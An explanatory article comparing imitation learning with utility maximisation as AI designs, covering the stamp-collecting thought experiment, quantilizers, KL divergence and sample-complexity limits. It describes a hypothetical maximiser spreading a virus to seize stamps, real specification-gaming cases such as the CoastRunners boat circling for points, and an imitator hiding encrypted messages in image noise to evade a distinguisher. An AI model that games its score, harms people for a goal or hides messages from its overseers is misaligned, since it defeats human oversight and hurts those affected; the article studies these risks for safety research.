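# Learning how people act on a single task, and whether that is easier than building a utility maximiser

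## What are an imitator and a utility maximiser?

An imitator and a utility maximiser are two designs for an artificial intelligence (AI) that carries out a task. A utility maximiser predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected score on a fixed goal. An imitator learns from examples of what people do, then acts as a person would in the same situation. AI safety researchers have long worried about maximisers, because a slightly wrong goal can lead a capable one to do something terrible. Imitating people seems safer, but it requires a model of how people choose, including the things they do only once in a thousand times, and it is not obvious that such a model is easier to build than a maximiser.

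### The stamp-collecting device

A well-known illustration of the maximiser comes from "The Stamp Collecting Device", an article by Nick Hay, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile page *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reproduces part of the article. In it, a stamp collector with an interest in AI builds a machine and connects it to the internet for one year. The machine can only send and receive packets, the small blocks of data that make up internet traffic.

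The device has an internal model of the universe, which holds a probability for each state the world might be in, predicts the packets that will arrive, and simulates the effect of any packets the device sends. For every possible sequence of outgoing packets, the device runs the model forward to the end of the year and counts the stamps collected in the final state. It then sends the sequence with the highest count. If the model allows several final states, the natural reading is that the device averages over them. It picks the sequence a with the largest sum of P(s | a) × N(s) over all final states s, where P(s | a) is the probability of ending in state s after sending a, and N(s) is the number of stamps in that state. This average is the "expected score" in the definition of a maximiser.

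Suppose the device compares two sequences of packets. The first logs in to an auction site and places sensible bids, and the collector ends the year with 2,000 stamps. The second spreads a virus that takes over other people's computers and bank accounts and uses them to acquire stamps. If the virus has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, and success would bring in a billion stamps, its expected score is ten million. That is five thousand times the score of the auction plan, so the device sends the virus. The score counts only stamps, so wrecked computers and stolen money don't lower it. The device also has no total at which to stop, because one more stamp always scores higher.

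None of the four steps in the design checks what the owner had in mind: "It simply selects the output maximizing the number of stamps." This is Hay's reply to the objection that such a clever machine would realise its owner never wanted this outcome, or would settle for 170,000 stamps. At the end of the story, the collector switches the device on and the world fills with stamps.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, brought the "deadly stamp collector" to a wider audience on the YouTube channel Computerphile in June 2015. The catalogue entry, TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), gives the subject as the danger of assuming that general artificial intelligence will be the same as human intelligence. Two months before the video, Nate Soares (2015) had also written about a stamp-collecting robot, in *The Stamp Collector*. Some philosophers in the story decide that the robot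 must be trying to raise a stamp counter in its head, not to collect stamps, because it only has access to its own memory. Someone then offers it a choice between one real stamp and ten extra points on the counter, and it takes the stamp. The robot ranks its actions only by what it predicts they will do to the world, which an imitator does not do.

Nobody could build Hay's device as described. A single full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes has 2 to the power of 12,000 possible contents, a number with more than 3,600 digits, and the device would have to consider every possible year-long sequence of packets. But much weaker systems that people have built go wrong in the same way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cases. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to score best by driving in a small circle and hitting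 the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. The boat program came from reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) and the creatures from simulated evolution, so neither needed a model of the universe. In both cases the score left out something that the designers took for granted, and pushing the score up produced behaviour that exploited the omission.

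### The imitator

An imitator with the same internet connection uses the collector's budget, the auction page on the screen and the messages so far to estimate how likely a person would be to take each possible next action. It then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. No part of it counts stamps. Most of the time it will browse listings, place a bid or write to a dealer. If the estimates are right, it will release a virus about as often as a human stamp collector would.

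In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) formalise this by treating both the imitator and the demonstrator (the person or people it copies) as policies, which are rules that give a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. They add that an imitator does not have to learn how its environment responds to its actions. Hay's device has to predict what a packet will do, whereas the imitator only has to predict whether a person would send it. In theory, this leaves the imitator much less to learn. It is less clear how much less in practice, because people choose packets with results in mind, and predicting their choices well may require taking those results into account.

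The basic way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning. Someone records people doing the task and splits the recording into pairs, each containing a situation and the action the person took in it. An engineer then trains a program, now usually a neural network, to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train software to label photographs, with the person's action as the label. Carey trained an imitator this way for Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car is stuck between two hills. The experimenter played 901 rounds by hand, and a two-layer network with 20 nodes learned from the recordings without needing a score.

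### The human distribution, log loss and KL divergence

Behaviour cloning aims to recover the human distribution, which is the probability of each action a person might take in a specified situation with specified information. For example, suppose collectors with fifty pounds to spend and a free Saturday buy stamps online with probability 0.70, visit a stamp fair with probability 0.25, and trade with a friend with probability 0.05.

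An imitator that always bought online would match the person 70% of the time, and no other fixed choice would do better. It would still be a poor imitation, since real collectors sometimes go to fairs. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding by feel each time whether the place should have a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and so on. A client might want a star two nights in three. The agent could not write these probabilities down, but the clients notice if the mix is wrong, and they quit once the evidence for some other mix reaches 100 to 1. An imitator that always chose the likelier option would send this client to a starred restaurant every night. Each starred restaurant is 1.5 times as probable from an agent who always picks them as from one who picks them two nights in three, so after twelve in a row the evidence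 reaches about 130 to 1 and the client quits.

So an imitator needs a measure of success that rewards correct probabilities and does more than count correct guesses. The usual one is log loss, the penalty for a prediction, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 1 for something that happens costs nothing, a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a forecast of 0 costs infinitely much. Here is a slightly wrong imitator of the stamp collector:

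| Action | Human distribution | Imitator's estimate | Log loss when a person does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy online | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Visit a fair | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| Trade with a friend | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Weighting each penalty by how often people take the action gives an average log loss of 0.788. An imitator with exactly the right probabilities would average 0.746, which is above zero because people vary in what they do. No other set of probabilities would give a lower average, so behaviour cloning with log loss pushes a program towards the whole human distribution rather than a single best guess.

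The gap between the two averages, 0.042, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the imitator's estimate from the human distribution. For a true distribution P and an estimate Q, it is the sum over all actions of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)). It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. In the stamp example, the divergence arises almost entirely because the imitator underestimates how often people trade with a friend. People do so one time in twenty, but the imitator puts the chance at one in a hundred. Being wrong by a factor of five on this rare action adds more to the divergence than being slightly off on the common ones.

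KL divergence changes when P and Q swap places, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Weighting by the imitator's probabilities instead of the human ones gives 0.026 for the same pair of distributions. The difference can be much bigger. Suppose the imitator gives 0.74 to buying online, 0.26 to the fair and zero to trading with a friend. With human weights the divergence is infinite, because people sometimes take an action to which the imitator gives zero probability. With the imitator's weights it is about 0.05, because an action that the imitator never takes drops out of the sum. The order therefore determines how heavily the measure penalises an imitator for missing part of the tail (the actions that people take very rarely).

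In practice, an engineer can work out the average log loss from a record of what people did, but turning this into a KL divergence means subtracting the 0.746, which depends on the true human distribution, and nobody has that. A loss of 0.788 could come from a slightly wrong imitator of these collectors or from a perfect imitator of slightly less predictable ones.

### Designs that mix the two

Few of the AI systems people use are purely imitators or purely utility maximisers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the cutting-edge language models of the time as products of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The training rewards results, and the penalty grows as the model drifts away from a "base policy" that only predicts.

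The quantilizer, an older proposal, mixes the two more cleanly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed it with accidents like Hay's in mind. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, called the base distribution, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. If fairs yield the most stamps and buying online comes next, a quantilizer with q at one half, working from the human distribution above, goes to the fair half the time and buys online the other half. With q at 1 it is an imitator, as Carey notes, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people might do. Taylor also proved a limit on how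 much expected harm the selection can add.

All of this assumes a base distribution. MIRI suggests a set of actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them", which led people to ask where the weights would come from. Carey's quantilizers had to work from recorded samples of human play, without access to the base distribution itself.

### Easier in what sense?

Whether a human distribution is easier to obtain than a maximiser depends on what "easier" means. In the stamp example, the maximiser seems easier to specify. Hay's goal is just the number of stamps, while nobody could write out the probabilities of everything a collector might do with an internet connection. A builder can point to recordings of collectors instead, but must then say which collectors, and what they knew at the time. The maximiser's advantage also shrinks if the goal has to capture what the collector really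 wanted. Carey observes that for many tasks, the best available score only roughly matches the designer's intentions.

The two designs have to learn different things from data. The maximiser's model has to predict the effects of packets that nobody has ever sent, and records of ordinary stamp buying contain little about those effects. The imitator needs examples of the choices people make, which are plentiful for common choices but scarce for rare ones.

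The two systems also differ in how much computation they need to run. No computer could carry out Hay's exhaustive search, so a working maximiser has to search a small part of the possibilities and may miss the plans that make the thought experiment frightening. A cloned network like Carey's needs little computation because it only calculates its probabilities and draws an action from them, though those probabilities may still be poor.

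Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, because that would make it a very bad imitator. They assume a system that already imitates people well, and their argument doesn't establish how hard it would be to build one.

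## Which human distribution should be copied, and what counts as close?

In the stamp example, collectors with fifty pounds and a free Saturday buy online with probability 0.70. This could mean that each collector has a 70% chance of buying online every week, or that 70% of collectors always buy online and the rest never do. A record of one Saturday per collector would look the same in both cases. Over ten Saturdays, though, only about 3% of collectors would buy online every time in the first case, compared with 70% in the second. Before training starts, whoever builds an imitator has to choose whether it should act like one collector or like a new one drawn at random each week, and make several other choices of this kind.

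### Whose name does it give?

Michael Cohen, lead author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, described one possible set-up in an online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?* A household works at a computer, taking turns so that everyone gets time off. What they type counts as their actions, and everything they see or hear in between counts as an observation. The imitator learns to type what they would type, with roughly the same probabilities.

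Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked what those probabilities were. If the records came from many people, would the imitator copy one person throughout, or choose again for each action? If it chose again each time, it might give a different name whenever someone asked who it was.

Cohen proposed combining all the records into one long history and labelling each observation with the number of the household that received it. To make the imitator act like household 2, an operator puts that household's label on the imitator's next observations. The imitator can still learn from every household's records. An operator with no preference can let it pick a household at random and act like that household for a fixed period. Within a household, the name changes only as often as the real people swap shifts.

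### Is the person unpredictable, or is the imitator unsure?

Labels don't remove every inconsistency. Cohen's design is a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighted by how well each fits the record. The hypotheses are computer programs, and the imitator updates their weights only when a human chooses an action. Wei Dai pointed out that two programs might both fit the record well, one modelling a household where it is sunny and the other a household where it is raining. If the two have equal weight and the imitator picks one at random for each reply, it will contradict itself half the time when asked about the weather twice.

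Cohen had not noticed the problem and proposed fixing it by drawing a whole run of actions jointly. This amounts to picking one program at random and following it until a human next takes over. The actions just before a human's turn can still contradict those just after it. Cohen expected these contradictions to become rarer but thought there should be a way to avoid them.

As the weather example shows, a probability of one half can describe either a person who wavers or a consistent person whose answer the imitator doesn't know. Log loss can distinguish these cases only if it is measured on at least two actions together. If the household always gives the same answer, an imitator that draws independently gives "sunny, sunny" a probability of one quarter and has a loss of 1.39 when it happens. An imitator that draws jointly gives it one half and has a loss of 0.69. Cohen's design also needs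 this distinction because the imitator hands control back to the household whenever it expects to learn from what they do. Someone who decides by tossing a fair coin is hard to predict, but the imitator learns nothing from watching another toss.

### What does the copied person know?

An AI may have no hands, or forty cameras, so it is not obvious what a human "would do in its situation". In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano suggests imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control, so that everything the user does comes out in the same format as the AI's own output. The user will have information that the AI lacks, but the AI can predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings.

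Remote control deals with the format, at least for software, but it works less well for robots. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, point out that wear and manufacturing faults make two robots of the same model move differently, so one may be unable to reproduce what a person did while remotely controlling the other.

The extra information causes more trouble than Christiano's answer suggests. Suppose half the stamps on offer have a hidden repair on the back, and a collector who handles each stamp before buying takes only the sound ones. The imitator sees only a scan of the front, so it can do no better than buy each stamp with probability one half. This matches the human distribution given the scan exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, but the imitator buys half of the repaired stamps and the collector buys none. *Guided Policy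 Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher like this "inimitable", because the student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of drivers at a junction who read hand gestures that a self-driving car can't recognise.

This weakens the main safety advantage Christiano sees in a copycat, that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". The collector would never knowingly buy a repaired stamp. A builder could instead make the demonstrator work from the same scans, but that changes the human distribution. A person who can see only the front of a stamp may ask the seller for a picture of the back, and no recording of collectors handling stamps would contain that request.

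Memories raise the same difficulty. Wei Dai asked where an imitator's childhood memories would come from. Cohen replied that a good enough imitation would have them, although they would be false. If the recorded tasks never touched on childhood, the imitator would presumably make up something plausible, but Cohen did not know what computation would produce it. Wei Dai wondered whether the imitator would stick to the same memories later, and whether it might panic if it realised they were invented. Sampling its actions jointly helps keep the memories consistent. For the worry about panic, Cohen's test was to ask what the real people would do if they were called in at that moment, but this helps little because those people did have childhoods.

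The imitator's speed also changes the human behaviour it copies. It may work much faster than the household can read, so anyone who steps in can review only part of what has happened, perhaps the last hundred actions. The imitator then learns to act like someone who knows only that part. Wei Dai pointed out that, when writing software, even a perfect imitator would act like a programmer who loses all memory between steps and has to rely on notes and earlier work. Cohen agreed, and withdrew an earlier suggestion that such systems could learn new skills from a textbook. An exact copy of this human distribution would therefore program worse than the same people do on an ordinary working day.

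### Plans, keystrokes or packets?

Cohen added that one action could be a large chunk of a program and need not be a single character. A collector thinks in plans, such as bidding up to forty pounds for a set of Victorian stamps, while the keyboard records keystrokes and the computer sends packets, which nobody chooses individually. A builder could train an imitator on plans, keystrokes or packets.

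In principle the choice makes no difference. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything before it, so the divergences of the steps add up to the divergence of the whole. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, use this rule to measure how closely a student system copies a teacher over a complete episode. Small divergences can add up to a large one. An average divergence of 0.001 per keystroke would be very hard to notice, but over a letter of 2,000 keystrokes it comes to 2, far more than the 0.042 of the slightly wrong imitator in the stamp table.

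The unit does matter when the imitator can't match its source exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove that when a system predicts one step at a time with log loss, its error can be a multiple of the error of the best model available to it, and that this multiple grows with the length of the sequence. No step-by-step training objective avoids this growth. Comparing whole sequences avoids it, but according to Liu and colleagues the known algorithms for doing so are computationally inefficient. A letter that takes 2,000 steps when each keystroke is a step takes only one when the step is a plan, so training on plans would reduce the problem, though a builder will have recorded far fewer plans than keystrokes.

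The unit also affects what belongs to the tail. A plan made up of twenty choices, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. If a builder stops the imitator from pressing improbable keys, the imitator will make fewer typing errors but can still carry out this plan, because no single choice in it is improbable.

### The robot that can't stack quickly

So far we have assumed that the imitator can produce whatever distribution its builder chooses. Christiano expects that most real systems won't be able to, because people and machines are good at different things. He argues that it then becomes unclear what mimicry means.

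In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure.

With the robot's probabilities as weights, a robot that fails every time has a KL divergence from the human of 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot stacks slowly even occasionally, the divergence is infinite, because the human never stacks slowly and the sum then includes a division by zero. With the human's probabilities as weights, the divergence is infinite for every robot, because the human stacks quickly 95% of the time and no robot ever does.

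Infinite values are awkward, so some researchers use a measure that avoids them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the squared Hellinger distance alongside KL divergence. This distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities, and it always lies between 0 and 2. The table compares three robots on both measures. It also shows how often each robot would match the human's action on a given trial, and how often an ideal observer who saw one trial could tell whether the human or the robot had acted.

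| Robot | Does the same as the human | KL, robot's weights | KL, human's weights | Squared Hellinger distance | Observer guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | infinite | 1.55 | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite | 2.00 | 100% |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | infinite | 1.90 | 97.5% |

Christiano says that a robot that always fails is the best mimic by three natural standards: it is the most likely to match the human, it minimises the KL divergence, and it is the hardest to tell apart from the human. The first claim is right, and so is the second if the divergence is weighted by the robot's probabilities. The third depends on how the observer is scored. An observer who only names a suspect does equally well against the robot that always fails and the robot in the last row. If the observer states a probability and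 is scored by log loss, the robot that always fails is harder to spot: the observer's average loss is 0.10 against that robot and 0.03 against the one in the last row.

It barely helps to assume that the human occasionally stacks slowly. When closeness is measured with the robot's weights, an imitator that can perform only some of the human's actions gets closest by keeping the human's relative odds among those actions. If the human stacked slowly once in a thousand trials and failed fifty times, the best imitator limited to those two outcomes would stack slowly about 2% of the time and fail the rest.

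Describing the actions more coarsely does help. If the record includes only whether the tower was standing at the end, the robot in the last row matches the human perfectly, so its divergence is zero in both directions. But to leave out the time, the builder has to know that speed doesn't matter for this task, and imitation was appealing because nobody would have to write down what matters.

Liu and colleagues give the usual argument for weighting by the imitator's probabilities. A student system often lacks the capacity to reproduce everything its teacher does. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities pushes the student to cover the whole range, while weighting by its own lets it concentrate on the part it can manage. This is sensible when that part is good, but in the block example it consists of the failures. The paper's proofs don't rule this out, because they compare the trained student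 with the best available student as judged by the same divergence. One set of guarantees also assumes a fixed limit on how many times more often a student does something than the teacher does. A robot that always fails meets that condition with a factor of 20, but a robot that ever stacks slowly can't meet it.

The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does. Christiano concludes that the obvious response is to fall back on maximisation. The robot could work out a goal from the human's behaviour and pursue it, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce what the human meant to do. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take the first route. They argue that a learner that can't copy an expert everywhere has to practise in its environment, because it can find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious only that way. A humanoid robot might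 be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not to reach that point, in which case training it from there is no use. Their method learns a score that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the learner's score. It works, but it brings back the search for high scores that imitation was meant to avoid.

Cohen was not persuaded by the block example. Cohen replied that a good sequence predictor minimises the divergence with the human's weights, so it will learn everything a person can do that it is able to learn. It might fail as the robot does if it had too few samples or approximated ideal prediction badly. Cohen called wanting the robot simply to get the blocks stacked a wish for safe general AI, which would be better than imitation if it were available. The reply doesn't settle the robot's case, since Cohen's preferred divergence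 is infinite for every row of the table and can't rank them. The reply is stronger for an imitator at a keyboard, which can type anything a person can and lacks only the ability to work out what to type.

### Fooling a judge or predicting the answer

Taylor and colleagues (2016) ask whether any measurable score always rises as a system gets better at imitating a human. In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compares two candidate scores for a system that has to answer questions the way a particular person would.

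The first uses a second AI, the distinguisher, which tries to tell whether an answer came from the person or the imitator. The imitator scores by fooling it. Suppose the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. Checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, so the distinguisher catches the imitator every time and the failure is obvious. If an efficient way to imitate the person exists, an imitator that uses it will score well.

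But the imitator only has to match the person in ways the distinguisher can detect. Taylor and colleagues say that if the distinguisher can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that needn't be correct. A cleverer distinguisher doesn't always help. In their second example, the person produces photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs with secret messages hidden in them. The messages can sit in the lowest-order bits of the image, which look like random noise in an ordinary photograph. If the imitator encrypts the messages so that only some third party can read them, a distinguisher without the key can't tell them from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator.

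Taylor's other candidate, "retrodiction", applies log loss to the person's whole answers. This removes the incentive to hide messages. For example, ten bits of noise can form 1,024 patterns, which all appear equally often in real photographs. An imitator that signals by using half of the patterns three-quarters of the time has an average loss 0.14 higher per photograph than one that uses them all equally.

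On the Sudoku, however, retrodiction does worse. An imitator that has narrowed a puzzle down to 1,000 equally plausible grids has a log loss of 6.9. As with the stamp collectors, a perfect imitator of a less predictable person could have the same loss, so you can't tell from the score alone that this imitator can't do Sudoku. When it has to answer, it picks one of the grids at random and is wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

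The Sudoku example also shows how Cohen's choice of weights affects a limited imitator. Suppose the person solves 95% of puzzles and gives up on the rest. With the human's weights, which Cohen uses, the imitator's best policy is to give up 5% of the time and otherwise submit a guess, which is almost always wrong. With the imitator's weights, its best policy is to give up every time, which scores ln 20, the same as the robot that always knocks over the blocks. So Cohen is right that his measure doesn't reward giving up, but it leads to wrong answers of a kind the person never gives.

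Taylor's other reservation about retrodiction was that an imitator can sometimes produce the right kind of answer easily without being able to calculate how probable any given answer was. For example, if someone secretly picks two large primes and writes down their product, a program can quickly do the same. But to calculate how likely the person was to write a given number, the program has to find out whether that number is the product of two large primes, and factoring is thought to be far harder than multiplying. Taylor and colleagues worried about this in variational autoencoders, a type of neural network that generates data from hidden variables, because these networks can efficiently imitate a person only through steps that they can also run backwards.

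Engineers have since largely avoided the problem. The systems behind conversational AI produce an answer one piece at a time and give each piece a probability. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the exact log probability of the whole answer, which a variational autoencoder can't feasibly compute. Retrodiction therefore takes little extra computation, and it is how today's language models first learn from human text. But this method doesn't guarantee that a machine that can efficiently imitate a person can also efficiently give the person's answers a high probability, which is the guarantee Taylor found missing. Prime numbers, for example, are just as hard to predict digit by digit. In a comment on Taylor's page, Cohen said that supervised learning would be enough if it approximated ideal reasoning well, but admitted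 that this was a "non-answer".

### Meeting halfway

All of these schemes treat the human's behaviour as fixed and have the machine match it as closely as it can. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human adapt too. The scheme is a game between Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI that is learning the task; and Eva, another AI, who sees a piece of work and guesses which of the other two did it. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur.

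In the block example, Hugh would notice that Eva identifies him by his speed and would start taking ten seconds to stack the blocks. Arthur could then copy him exactly. Failing would no longer help Arthur, because Hugh never fails and Eva can tell a standing tower from a collapsed one. Hugh decides that speed is unimportant when he slows down, so nobody has to decide it in advance.

The game ends when one of the players is stuck. If Eva is stuck, Arthur has learned the task. Otherwise, either Hugh can't complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. The scheme can teach only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way to move. Cohen thought this looked like the worst of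 both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. The scheme does better than imitation in the block example, but only because Hugh can work slowly.

The scheme is also hard for Hugh, who has to understand how Eva can tell his actions from Arthur's. Christiano suggests that Eva might explain her judgments or give detailed enough feedback for Hugh to learn by trial and error, and that Hugh may need other AI assistants. To save labour, the finished system would usually act without him. It would occasionally pause before acting, either at random or when another program flagged a possible mistake. Hugh would then choose an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would try to tell the two apart. Arthur would gain a point if she guessed wrong and lose one if she guessed right.

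Robotics researchers have tested a similar idea with a neural network in Hugh's place. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with information its student lacked, and penalised the teacher whenever the student could not predict its actions. One test was a maze with a path through lava. The teacher could see the path, but the student couldn't tell path from lava. A teacher trained without the penalty took the path, and students that tried to copy it failed. The penalised teacher went around the outside of the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

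The benefit was less clear for a simulated quadrotor drone flying among pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, while the student had only a forward-facing camera. Every teacher succeeded in more than 98% of flights, but students trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in only 5%. Students trained with the full method succeeded in 46% and learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. Most of that gain came from other parts of the design, since a version in which the student had no influence on the teacher reached 38%. Results also varied by about 11 percentage points over three training runs. The penalised teacher was still maximising a reward, whereas Christiano's scheme relies only on Hugh's own effort to find a way of doing the task that Arthur can copy.

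## Why is the distribution hard to learn from examples?

Once a builder has decided whose behaviour to copy and how to measure closeness to it, the imitator still has to learn the probabilities from a finite record. This is easy if people choose among three ways of spending a Saturday, because the builder can count how often they choose each. It gets much harder when people make many choices in a row or occasionally do something very unusual.

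### How many examples does counting take?

Statisticians often measure the error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the true and estimated probabilities. If the distance is 0.05, as it is for the slightly wrong imitator in the stamp table, no event's estimated probability is off by more than 0.05.

*A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) proves that learning an arbitrary distribution over k outcomes to within a distance e takes on the order of k/e² samples. Suppose an action has probability p and the record holds n independent choices. The action's share of those choices typically differs from p by about the square root of p/n. The sum of these differences over all k actions is largest when the actions are equally likely, and is then about the square root of k/n. The distance is half that sum, so reducing it to e takes about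 k/(4e²) choices. For three actions and a distance of 0.01, that is 7,500 Saturdays. If the distribution could be anything, no method beats counting by more than a constant factor.

A stamp hunt of 20 decisions with 10 options each can go 10^20 different ways, so learning the distribution even to within an error of 0.1 would take about 2.5 × 10^21 recorded hunts. If eight billion people each completed one hunt per second, they would need about 10,000 years. Real hunts don't have a fixed list of options, since a message to a dealer can be any length. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) points out that with infinitely many possible outcomes, no sample size is enough for every distribution. An imitator can learn only if human behaviour has some structure that makes recorded hunts informative about unrecorded ones.

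### What structure saves, and what it loses

Suppose each choice depends only on the one before it. The first choice takes nine free numbers to describe, because its ten probabilities have to add up to one. Each of the 19 later choices takes nine numbers for each of the ten things the collector might have just done. The total is 9 + 19 × 90 = 1,719. Substituting this for k in the formula gives roughly 43,000 hunts for an error of 0.1. If the choices didn't depend on each other at all, which is the case *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) studies, 180 numbers would be enough.

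The saving is smaller for rare behaviour. If one collector in 10,000 writes to a museum at the fifth step, 43,000 hunts contain about four examples of what people do next. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) gives nearly exact limits on the error in learning such a chain when none of its probabilities is close to zero. A human distribution with a tail of rare actions doesn't meet that condition.

Assuming that only the last choice matters also discards all earlier choices. A collector with fifty pounds stops buying when the money runs out. An imitator whose only information is that it has just bid ten pounds acts the same way whether that was its first bid or its sixth, so it will sometimes spend money it doesn't have. The builder could add the remaining balance to each situation, but with 51 possible balances in whole pounds, the table would become about fifty times larger. Adding which stamps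 the collector already owns would multiply it again.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in recordings of people controlling a robot. In one task, the robot has to grasp a drawer handle and pull. People pause at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, while the scene barely changes. If they always waited nine steps and pulled on the tenth, an imitator that sees only the current scene would learn to pull with probability one in ten at every step. It would pull within the first three steps 27% of the time and still be waiting after twenty steps 12% of the time.

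Across 90 simulated tasks, imitators that used only the current observation succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, while those that chose each action from an observation several steps old succeeded in 94.0%. Forgetting the past explains only part of this gap, because the improvement on a task had little to do with how strongly people's actions there depended on the past. Lazzati and colleagues report that imitators given their whole history usually perform very poorly. They attribute this to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with length, so that a small set of recordings covers hardly any of them.

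### One in a million

Suppose nobody in the record ever released a virus. If collectors release one with probability p at each choice, the chance of seeing no releases in n choices is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a builder needs enough choices that this chance would be only 5% if p were one in a million. That requires n × p to be about ln 20, or 3.0, so n has to be about three million. A thousand collectors making sixty choices a week would take fifty weeks to produce that many, and all the choices would have to come from the relevant situation or ones very like it.

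Even then, the builder has ruled out only one action, chosen in advance. If there are 10,000 strange things that a collector might do, each with probability one in a million, together they make up 1% of choices. After a million choices, about 3,700 of these things will still not have happened, so the chance that the next choice is something new is about 0.37%, or one in 270.

An imitator that only counted would give all of these actions a probability of zero. Canonne notes that, without strong assumptions about the true distribution, no finite number of samples guarantees that such an imitator has a finite KL divergence with the human's weights. The usual fix is to add a constant to every count. If there are 1,000 possible actions, the record holds a million choices, and the builder adds one to each count, an action that never occurred gets a probability of about one in a million, whether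 people do it once in ten million choices or never. That estimate comes from the builder's constant and contains no information about viruses. A neural network extrapolates from similar actions, which may work better, but the builder can't check this from the record.

Average log loss doesn't reveal these errors either. If people release a virus once in a million choices and the imitator puts the chance at one in ten thousand, its average loss rises by only about 0.00009. A perfect imitator of the stamp collectors has a loss of 0.746, and over n choices the measured average typically varies by about 0.68 divided by the square root of n. The builder would need about fifty million choices to make this random variation as small as the 0.00009 increase. Until a virus appears in the record, the model with the lowest loss gives it zero probability. The error matters much more in a system that searches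 the imitator's options for the highest score than in an imitator that draws its actions at random, where it may seem tolerable.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In a stamp hunt, each action helps determine the next situation, so a mistake can take the imitator somewhere no demonstrator went. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action with probability e in the situations the demonstrator reaches, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over T steps, its expected loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²e. With T = 100 and e = 0.01, that is 100, the largest loss possible in 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected extra loss would be at most 1.

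The bound is a worst case. If the imitator never recovers from its first wrong action, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for a case in which a second slip can undo the first. For example, a collector might mount stamps alternately on left-hand and right-hand pages, while an imitator chooses each page by looking at where the last stamp went. After one slip, every stamp goes on the wrong side until another slip restores the order. With a slip rate of one in a hundred, the formula gives about 29 misplaced stamps out of 100.

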